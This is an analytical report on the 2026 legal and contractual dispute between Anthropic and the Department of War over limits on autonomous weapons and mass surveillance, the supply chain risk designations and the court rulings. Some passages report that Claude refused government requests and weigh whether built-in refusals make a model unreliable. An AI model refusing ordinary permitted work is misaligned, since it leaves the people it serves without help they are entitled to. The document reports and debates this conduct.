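Claude keeps its training on a classified network, so refusal is the one limit that works without an observer. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He saw this as a reason to exclude it, because a commander can't rely on a tool that might refuse an order. But the refusals at the CDC came from the commercial model, and Claude Gov refuses less. The department also tests each version before using it and can reject one that refuses too often.

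A model also has to assess a request from the text it receives. Claude might well refuse an instruction to track every critic of the government. But if Maven sends it a list of coordinates to put in order, Claude cannot verify whether a person will check the result before anyone fires.

Limits that a lab can't monitor probably restrain large programmes better than single operations. A system for monitoring millions of Americans would need lawyers to approve it, contractors to build it and a budget to store the data, and any of those people might object or talk to a journalist. Unit 8200's archive was big enough to leave traces in Microsoft's accounts. A single misuse of a model during a night of strikes could be recorded only in classified logs.

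## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

For most of 2025, the Department of War used Claude on Anthropic's terms. In July, its digital and AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the department already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its two lawsuits over the events that followed, states that the department did not object to these limits when it began using the models.

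### A new official reads the contract

Under Secretary Emil Michael, who took over the department's AI work in August 2025, described the dispute to the technology publication Pirate Wires (2026). He said the Anthropic contract contained "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". One term prohibited using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with missiles, bombs or other physical force). He thought the contract would have suited an insurance company better than a military.

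That autumn, the two sides began discussing Claude's deployment on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language from 4 December until 4 March.

Michael described "three months of knockdown, drag-out negotiations", but Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, told the court that the talks had stayed "cordial and amicable". Michael did not dispute this in his own declarations, according to Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

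Michael used scenarios to argue against the ban on autonomous weapons. In one, hundreds of drones attack a military base at night, too many for people to shoot down, and an AI system could destroy them with a laser. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles are 90 seconds away. Michael said Anthropic's negotiators thought this might deserve an exception too, but wanted him to call them each time he needed one. Anthropic called that "patently false". Michael answered that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

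The court record does not settle who is right. Anthropic says it proposed contract language that expressly gave up any approval role in military operations. But if a contract bans a use and only the supplier can waive the ban, officials must ask the supplier for a waiver, whatever the contract calls it. For missile defence, a waiver is useful only if the supplier grants it in advance.

### January 2026

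Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January made Michael's demand the policy for all AI suppliers. Defense One (2026) reported that the order to use "any lawful use" language came in a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In the same section, Hegseth told the department not to use models whose ideological "tuning" made their answers less truthful. The department had until 8 July to put the new language into contracts, but Hegseth later gave Anthropic a deadline more than four months earlier.

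Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with the New York Times. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael suspected Anthropic of leaking the negotiations to attract OpenAI's researchers and customers who disliked President Trump. Amodei complained to Michael about public comments by senior officials.

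Michael said in an interview that the real "trigger point" came after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, in a raid that involved Palantir. He thereby tied the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use to Venezuela, whereas his court declaration had linked it only to an unnamed operation. He saw the question as an attempt to get classified information and as a hint that Anthropic might withdraw its software if it disapproved of the answer. Anthropic called this account false and said it had raised no concerns with partners beyond routine technical discussions.

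Fortune (2026) reported that Michael had also been shocked to learn how much the department relied on Anthropic, which helps to explain his reaction. If a second model had been ready for classified work, he would have had much less reason to worry about one executive's question.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare mainly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. A mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

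This objection should weaken as models improve. A contract could have allowed for that by ending the ban once the models passed a specified test. Amodei also wanted proper oversight of such weapons, which depends on rules and training as well as better models.

Amodei objected to mass surveillance mainly because he thought it was wrong. He called it "incompatible with democratic values", though he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He gave the example of data that the government can buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. A model could combine these records, which may reveal very little individually, into a detailed picture of a person's life, and do so for millions of people. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

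Anthropic also objected to surveillance on reliability grounds, warning that Claude might accidentally break privacy laws by collecting more information about Americans than its user intended. This is a weak basis for a lasting ban, because a more reliable model would make fewer accidental intrusions but be better at deliberate mass surveillance. If reliability were Anthropic's only concern, it would have to drop the ban just as its models became most useful to a government that wanted to monitor everyone.

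In his emails to the department, Amodei relied heavily on engineering arguments. On 15 January he wrote that his proposals were based on Anthropic's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise. This was tactful, because officials can accept a supplier's advice about its own product more easily than its views on policy. But Anthropic also argued that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The charter states that purpose in very general terms, so this was management's interpretation of it.

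### The Pentagon's case

Michael argued that law and regulation already covered both uses. The department has its own policies and safety tests, and other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, add more rules. Defense One explained that under an "any lawful use" term, AI has to meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, rather than a special, higher one. On surveillance, Michael said "we're not the FBI" and that the department did not want to invade people's privacy.

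The argument is fairly strong for weapons. The laws of war apply to a strike whether a person or a machine chose the target, and armed forces have long experience testing weapons before using them. The argument is weaker for surveillance, because Amodei was objecting to data collection that the law allows. Michael did not deny that the department uses commercially obtained data, but he found it absurd for a company that buys databases and scrapes the internet to object to the government doing the same. The comparison is awkward for Anthropic, but an AI company can't arrest or prosecute the people in its training data. The department also includes the National Security Agency, which conducts surveillance.

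Michael's main practical complaint was about exceptions. "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department," he told Pirate Wires, "nor can I predict the future". He also said on a podcast that he could not foresee every use of AI over the next 20 years, according to Fine Day Radio. A commander needs to know before a crisis whether the software will be available, and a list of approved exceptions will always miss some cases.

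Michael also objected in principle to a private company dictating the military's options, and accused Amodei of having a "God complex", according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (Lazarus, 2026). Hegseth objected too, calling the limits a veto over military operations.

Amodei replied that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said he knew of no case in which the two limits had obstructed one. "Veto" is a misleading word for a ban that both sides agree to in advance, since the supplier does not review operations one by one. But an officer who urgently needed Claude for a banned purpose would probably see little difference between a ban and a veto.

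Michael's remaining argument in his March memorandum was that a supplier that can alter or withdraw its model is an operational risk. Anthropic could do neither to a model already on the department's networks, but it could refuse to supply the next one or train it differently. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a document of principles and values that the company writes. The department needs new versions to keep up, and the court accepted that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

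Michael expressed the same worry on a podcast. He said he wanted a "reliable, steady partner" for autonomous systems, "someone who's not going to wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported.

This risk is real with every AI supplier. OpenAI and Google also train their own models, and either could decline to deliver a new one. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left its lack of trust in Anthropic as the only difference. The risk is a good reason to test every new version and keep a second supplier. It justifies excluding only Anthropic if, and only if, the company's open refusal made it more likely to interfere with its models later. Anthropic replied that a company planning sabotage would have signed the contract without objecting.

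### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February, Amodei and Heck met Hegseth in Washington. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns or would ever hold a veto over it.

He ended the meeting by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems on security grounds. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

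Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. They are not strictly contradictory, since a department can depend on a product while distrusting its maker, but it is hard to believe that Hegseth feared sabotage if he was also considering forcing Anthropic to keep supplying him.

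At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it, including the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. Shortly after Trump's order, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

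The president's order covered agencies with no connection to weapons or surveillance. Judge Lin observed that it would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Within a week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models, and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access to them.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each citing a different procurement law, and sued over both on 9 March.

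### How far apart were the last drafts?

On the morning of 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. He appears to have attached new contract language, and he hoped it would work because he was "running out of time".

Lin's account of the email does not include the draft's wording, but judging from what each side said, the remaining gap on weapons seems to have been small. By Michael's account, Anthropic had accepted an exception for defending a base against drones. It was also open to automation in Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would have to hit very fast missiles within about 90 seconds. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and Michael spoke of autonomous systems as something that "someday" would be real, with early versions only beginning to appear.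 They disagreed mostly about who would decide when the technology was ready.

The gap on surveillance was probably wider. Michael complained that Anthropic did not want the department to use Claude to "bulk-collect public information on people", and Amodei had given purchased data as his main example of what the ban should prevent. Both men said they opposed spying on Americans, so they could have agreed to ban "mass surveillance" without defining it, but the two sides might then have argued about its meaning later.

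Hegseth had publicly insisted on "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, which left no room for any agreed exception. Michael's email suggests the department was more flexible in private. The department had also agreed that same week to add language on domestic surveillance to its contract with OpenAI. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public.

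A leak may have made that harder. The Information published an internal memorandum in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department said about them "straight up lies". The government's index dates the article to 4 March, so it can't have caused the designation, which Hegseth had signed the day before. But officials who read it would have had less reason to make concessions to Amodei.

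### What the refusal cost

The department cancelled the July 2025 agreement. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February 2026. The direct loss was therefore at most:

$200 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 1.4% of annualised revenue.

Even this overstates the yearly loss, because the $200 million was the maximum over two years. Spread evenly, it comes to $100 million a year, or about 0.7%. A company growing as fast as Anthropic could easily afford to lose that.

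The potential indirect losses were much larger. Anthropic had expected several hundred million dollars of recurring public-sector revenue in 2026, and billions over the next five years. After the announcements of 27 February, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

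Anthropic told the court that, if the government's measures remained fully in force, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the department. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling and about 14% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in February.

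Much of this danger came from Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, which reached far beyond the formal designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive tried to reassure customers that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. On 24 March, a government lawyer agreed in court that Hegseth's wider ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". For nearly four weeks before that, contractors had good reason to fear that a Claude subscription might lose them their Pentagon business, and switching to another model would have been much cheaper than taking that risk.

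Anthropic's figures were forecasts by its executives, who were trying to persuade a judge to intervene. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend one of the designations and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", MeriTalk reported. Anthropic's later results fit the court's description better than the company's warnings. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone exceeded its annualised revenue figure from February.

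But Lin had blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations on 26 March, so Anthropic never felt their full effect. Another lab facing the same ultimatum could not count on a court to step in within a month. Its directors would have to weigh the possible loss of billions, not just the value of one contract.

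## Can a government punish a lab for its limits?

A government that can't accept a lab's terms can buy from someone else. It can also ban its other contractors from using the lab's products in government work, or press them to stop dealing with the lab altogether. The Department of War tried all three measures against Anthropic in 2026.

Nobody disputes the department's right to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A ban goes further because it binds other companies. Palantir, for example, can't use Claude in its work for the department, even if it thinks Claude is the best model. A boycott extends to business that has nothing to do with the government. Under the boycott Hegseth announced on 27 February, an aircraft maker with a Pentagon contract could not have used Claude to answer questions from airlines.

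The government now concedes that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott. The ban is harder to assess because he imposed it under two statutes. One court has ruled against him on one statute, and another court has ruled for him on the other.

### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that global trade in information technology had left military networks open to attack. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Hegseth used the power it grants in 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The two statutes are worded similarly but differ in whose conduct counts as a risk, what warning the supplier gets and which court hears the case.

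| | § 3252 | FASCSA (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretary of War | The head of an agency |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
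| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None required in advance | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, or as soon as practicable afterwards if the matter is urgent |
| What it forbids | Supplying the department's national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor | Contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
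| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful (25 September) |

Section 3252 relies on checks inside the government instead of advance notice. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered. The department's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.

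A § 3252 designation covers only the Department of War. FASCSA also allows broader exclusion orders. The government had not issued one against Anthropic when the law firm Wiley published *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, which was before either court's final ruling.

The department could have taken a more ordinary route by letting the contract lapse or beginning debarment, the usual procedure for barring a contractor, which gives the company notice and a chance to respond. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, pointed out that the department instead chose a statute that agencies rarely use.

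### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled that three measures violated the First Amendment and Anthropic's right to due process: Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's announcement of 27 February, and the § 3252 designation. She had suspended all three in March. She could not review the FASCSA exclusion.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same without the speech.

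The government argued that a contract negotiation is not speech. Lin answered that Amodei had taken part in a public debate about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the First Amendment strongly protects such speech. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter a speaker. Lin inferred the government's motive mostly from what officials had written. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited the company's public statements in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. Hegseth and Trump had also acted the day after Amodei published his refusal.

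The government reasonably replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the trouble began only when it refused a contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the department had used Claude under Anthropic's limits for two years without anyone recording a concern about supply chain risk. But the demand for all lawful uses was also new in that period, so the timing fits a contract dispute about as well as a dispute over speech.

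The breadth of the measures is better evidence of punishment. A disagreement over two clauses in a military contract can't explain why housing regulators had to give up Claude, or why defence contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. Courts apply a more lenient test when the government reacts to speech as an employer or customer, but Lin thought these measures went well beyond what a customer does and would fail even that test. At a hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

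Lin ruled that due process required the government, except in an emergency, to give Anthropic its reasons and a chance to answer them before it officially called the company a danger to national security and took away its right to compete for federal work. Given that chance, Anthropic's engineers could have corrected Michael's belief that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Lin relied on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a Chinese military company without giving it a proper chance to object.

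Lin also ruled that the designation violated § 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier doesn't become an adversary just because it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The department had also skipped most of the internal checks. Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that didn't discuss milder measures.

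The government's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. Lin concluded that officials had decided on the punishment first and looked for reasons afterwards.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or had not clearly reached a final decision.

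Lin's ruling leaves the department free to stop using Claude, choose another supplier, and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Thayer, who had backed the department in court, still thought she had gone too far. He agreed that invoking "national security" can't end judicial review, but wrote that her decision discounts what the department "must be able to demand" from a supplier of critical AI. However, the ruling restricts what the department may do to a company that refuses its demands, and the department can still make any lawful demand a condition of buying.

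### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the FASCSA exclusion in the D.C. Circuit. In April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. Their order described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for Hegseth's decision, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

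At the hearing in May, Katsas was willing to set aside the officials' insults and the fear of a remote kill switch, but he said the department was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

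On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the statute. He relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, its past refusals of government requests, and the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

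Under FASCSA the department did not have to show a secret plot, and none of this suggests one. If the risk is that a product won't work when a commander needs it, it matters little whether the supplier announced the restriction or hid it. Lin had asked whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage the armed forces, while Katsas asked whether they could rely on Claude. The difference comes partly from the statutes, since a court can find a risk from "any person" without deciding that an American company is an adversary.

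But FASCSA also lists sabotage and malicious functions, so a reader could reasonably take "otherwise manipulate" to mean similar misconduct, which would not include a restriction the supplier has openly disclosed. Henderson dissented on the definition, which she thought did not cover Anthropic. At the May hearing, she had called the department's action an overreach and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

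The majority's evidence seems weak for a measure this severe, since the best-documented refusals came from the commercial version of Claude and Amodei had not objected to the overseas operation. The department can fairly respond that it shouldn't have to wait for a model to fail in combat. But that is a reason for caution about every lab, because one that signed the all-lawful-uses term could still deliver a model that refused an order.

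The ruling may therefore reach well beyond Anthropic. Some civilian drones have software that stops them from taking off near airports, so an army unit that bought them might be unable to fly them from its own airfield. On the majority's reading, an agency could argue that the drones posed a supply chain risk, even though hardly anyone would call the manufacturer a saboteur. The agency would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned about this broader reach in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

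Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. On due process, he held that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object. FASCSA normally requires that chance before an exclusion, but the department had relied on the exception for urgent cases.

In its brief, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it received notice on 4 March but did not get the determination until 19 March. The department reconsidered its decision, and Anthropic had the result by 4 June, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. By then the exclusion had been in force for three months. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the department's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months in the middle of a war.

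On the First Amendment, Katsas held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting stricter regulation of AI. This is probably the most important part of the decision for other labs, because a limit on military use expresses an opinion about what AI should do but takes effect as a contract term. Under the majority's reasoning, the First Amendment protects a lab from being excluded for publishing that opinion, but may not protect it if it insists on the term.

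### How both rulings can stand

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA exclusion, and its decisions don't bind a federal court in California, which follows Ninth Circuit precedent. Its ruling therefore doesn't reinstate the § 3252 designation, the boycott or Trump's order to other agencies, and Lin's ruling doesn't restore Claude's access to the department's systems.

The two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. He made the § 3252 designation and the FASCSA determination on the same day, and both rested largely on Michael's memorandum. Lin read that memorandum as showing punishment for speech, while Katsas read it as showing a response to a refused contract term. Some of the disagreement arises because Lin considered the president's insults and a boycott, while Katsas considered one procurement decision. But Lin held that the designation was retaliatory too, so the boycott doesn't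 fully explain the conflict.

The department used two statutes to exclude Claude from its contractors' work, and either exclusion was enough on its own, so Anthropic had to defeat both.

### What a contractor may do with Claude

A company that sells logistics software to supermarkets and to the Navy, for example, can't use Claude in its work on the Navy contract. In March, the department's chief information officer told officials to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with the defence industry. The company can still use Claude for its supermarket customers and its own payroll. It can also use Claude for a civilian agency such as NASA, if the agency agrees.

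The outcome is much less clear when the same code serves both sets of customers. Suppose the company's engineers used Claude to write a route-planning feature for supermarkets, and the Navy's version includes it. Claude helped make the Navy's product, even though it doesn't run on the Navy's computers. Trade associations told Lin that their members had "no clear guidance" about products that contain Claude-assisted work.

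A cautious company might decide that the distinction isn't worth the trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Other labs sell good models, and a company that makes a mistake could lose its Pentagon business. The lawful exclusion may therefore have some of the same effects as the unlawful boycott, even if no official calls for a boycott.

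The government itself has been less cautious. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. News reports cited by Lin indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it, although the department's March order to remove Anthropic's products covered the NSA. Lin took the talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. They could also have feared it but decided that the model was too useful to do without, which would be a reason to test Mythos carefully rather than exclude Anthropic.

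### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision, a process called rehearing en banc. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The meaning of the statute is one obvious ground for a rehearing. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while Congress's statements point to a narrower set of threats. Frazier accepts that such statements can't settle a case. Many judges give them little weight when the text seems clear, and "any person" is about as broad as wording can be.

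Under the federal rules, the government may answer the petition only if the court asks it to. The case against a rehearing is already in the majority's opinion. FASCSA leaves it to the Secretary to balance the risks of a new technology, and Katsas found that Hegseth had stayed within that authority. Requiring proof of bad intent would force the department to keep a supplier it didn't trust until the supplier did damage. Anthropic's best response is that the department could always have stopped buying, so a narrower reading would not force it to keep a supplier.

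The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to overrule such a panel, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is to do so. That also depends on how many rulings for the executive it left in place, and appeals courts grant very few of these petitions.

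Even if the judges agree to a rehearing, Claude won't return to defence work straight away. The court would normally vacate the panel's judgment, but Hegseth's determination would stay in force until the court struck it down or suspended it. The panel declined to suspend it in April. Meanwhile, contractors would keep replacing Claude, and some wouldn't switch back.

The California case could also reach higher courts. In April the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision replaced the temporary injunction with a permanent one, which the government would have to challenge in a new appeal. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about Hegseth's motive and the D.C. Circuit kept to Katsas's view, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the dispute.

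### The threat to compel Anthropic

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without the two restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Hegseth excluded Anthropic instead, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have let him get Claude on those terms.

The department would have faced at least two difficulties. First, regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were among those terms. The department might have replied that the terms weren't really fixed, because Anthropic had already loosened them for government customers. Second, removing the limits from the contract would not have changed the model. If Claude still refused a task, someone would have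 had to retrain it, and it is doubtful that a law about filling orders can make a company build a product it has never sold.

Trump made a vaguer threat three days later, warning that if Anthropic did not help during the six-month transition, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences.

Compelling a lab would threaten its limits more directly than excluding it does. An excluded lab loses sales, but it can keep its limits and hope the customer comes back. Under a successful compulsory order, the lab would still supply the customer but without its limits, and its directors, trustees and founders could no longer decide otherwise. The better a lab's model is compared with its rivals', the more reason a government has to compel the lab instead of replacing it.

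## What did the labs that signed agree to?

Anthropic's competitors accepted the term it had refused. By 23 February 2026, xAI had agreed to all lawful uses of Grok on classified networks. OpenAI followed on 27 February and Google in late April. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Department of War announced classified-network agreements with seven companies on 1 May and added an eighth, Oracle, a few hours later. OpenAI has published some of its clauses, but almost everything outsiders know about the other companies' classified terms comes from the press.

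### OpenAI's red lines and its clauses

OpenAI announced three red lines against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language it published is narrower. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that law, regulation, or Department policy already requires a person to make.

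The weapons clause therefore depends on how often law or policy requires human control. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. A commander might meet Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" by setting an area and a time limit and letting the machine choose individual targets. A department lawyer could argue that the directive seldom requires human control of a particular strike, in which case the contract seldom requires it either. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

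The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If ChatGPT ranks targets in Maven and an officer approves them, ChatGPT is not directing a weapon independently, even if the officer reviews the targets only briefly.

Such a condition also means the limit can change if the rules change. The table compares three ways of writing a limit on autonomous weapons.

| Wording | At signing | If the department later drops its human-control rule | If Congress later bans the use |
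|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ban | Prohibited | Still prohibited | Prohibited by contract and law |
| Ban wherever current rules require human control | Prohibited only where the rules require it | Permitted | Prohibited by contract and law |
| Ban wherever the rules at signing required human control | Prohibited only where the rules require it | Still prohibited where the old rules required it | Prohibited by law |

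Anthropic wanted the plain ban. OpenAI says it has the version fixed at signing, but its published text only partly supports this. The clause on testing autonomous systems cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023. The clause on human control cites "Department policy" without a date, and the one on intelligence cites "applicable DoD directives", which could easily mean whichever directives apply at the time. An unpublished clause may fix the date for all of them.

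The government can change how it interprets a law even if the law's text is frozen. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement scholar Tillipman (2026) points out that the government is the first to interpret what is lawful, and often the only one to do so during an operation. For example, a new legal memorandum could change what officials think the Fourth Amendment allows.

OpenAI says its cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons anyway, because they would need a model on board. This is a good argument for now. Even a Google DeepMind researcher who opposes military contracts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that today's large language models are too big and slow to embed in a drone. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to a drone by radio. As models and communications get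 faster, where the model runs will matter less.

### Buying Americans' locations in bulk

Suppose US Special Operations Command wants to follow militants abroad and buys a file of phone locations from a commercial broker. The file also includes Americans. The command has bought such data before, from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, according to Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*. Laperruque, a surveillance specialist, asks what would follow if just 1% of the users were American:

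98,000,000 × 0.01 = 980,000 people.

The government treats such purchases as lawful. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, but the executive branch has never publicly explained why buying the same information is different, and no independent court has reviewed the practice. If a contract allowed all lawful uses and added no other limits, the command could give the whole file to a model.

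OpenAI's February clauses would probably have allowed that too. They require intelligence work to have a defined foreign purpose, and tracking militants abroad is one. Their ban on "unconstrained monitoring" probably would not stop a command that could cite internal rules.

The March amendment is stricter. It prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This goes beyond restating existing law, because an officer who bought the file to follow American protesters would break OpenAI's contract even if the purchase was legal. The word "identifiable" matters because brokers can sell location records without names, and a phone's overnight location usually reveals its owner.

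The command in this example, however, is not looking for Americans, though it expects to receive their records along with the others. The government has traditionally called this incidental collection. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" for this reason. The command would probably be allowed to have the model sort the full file by travel pattern, even though the model would process the movements of nearly a million Americans.

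An analyst might later ask which American phones in the file had visited a particular mosque. That looks like deliberate tracking through the "use" of purchased data, which the amendment forbids on its natural reading. The department could respond with the government's long-held position that surveillance happens when it collects information, not when officials search what they already hold. That argument fits badly with the word "use", but the published clauses don't define "surveillance", "tracking" or "monitoring". Tillipman adds that the amendment opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the department could read as making the whole prohibition depend on its own view of the law.

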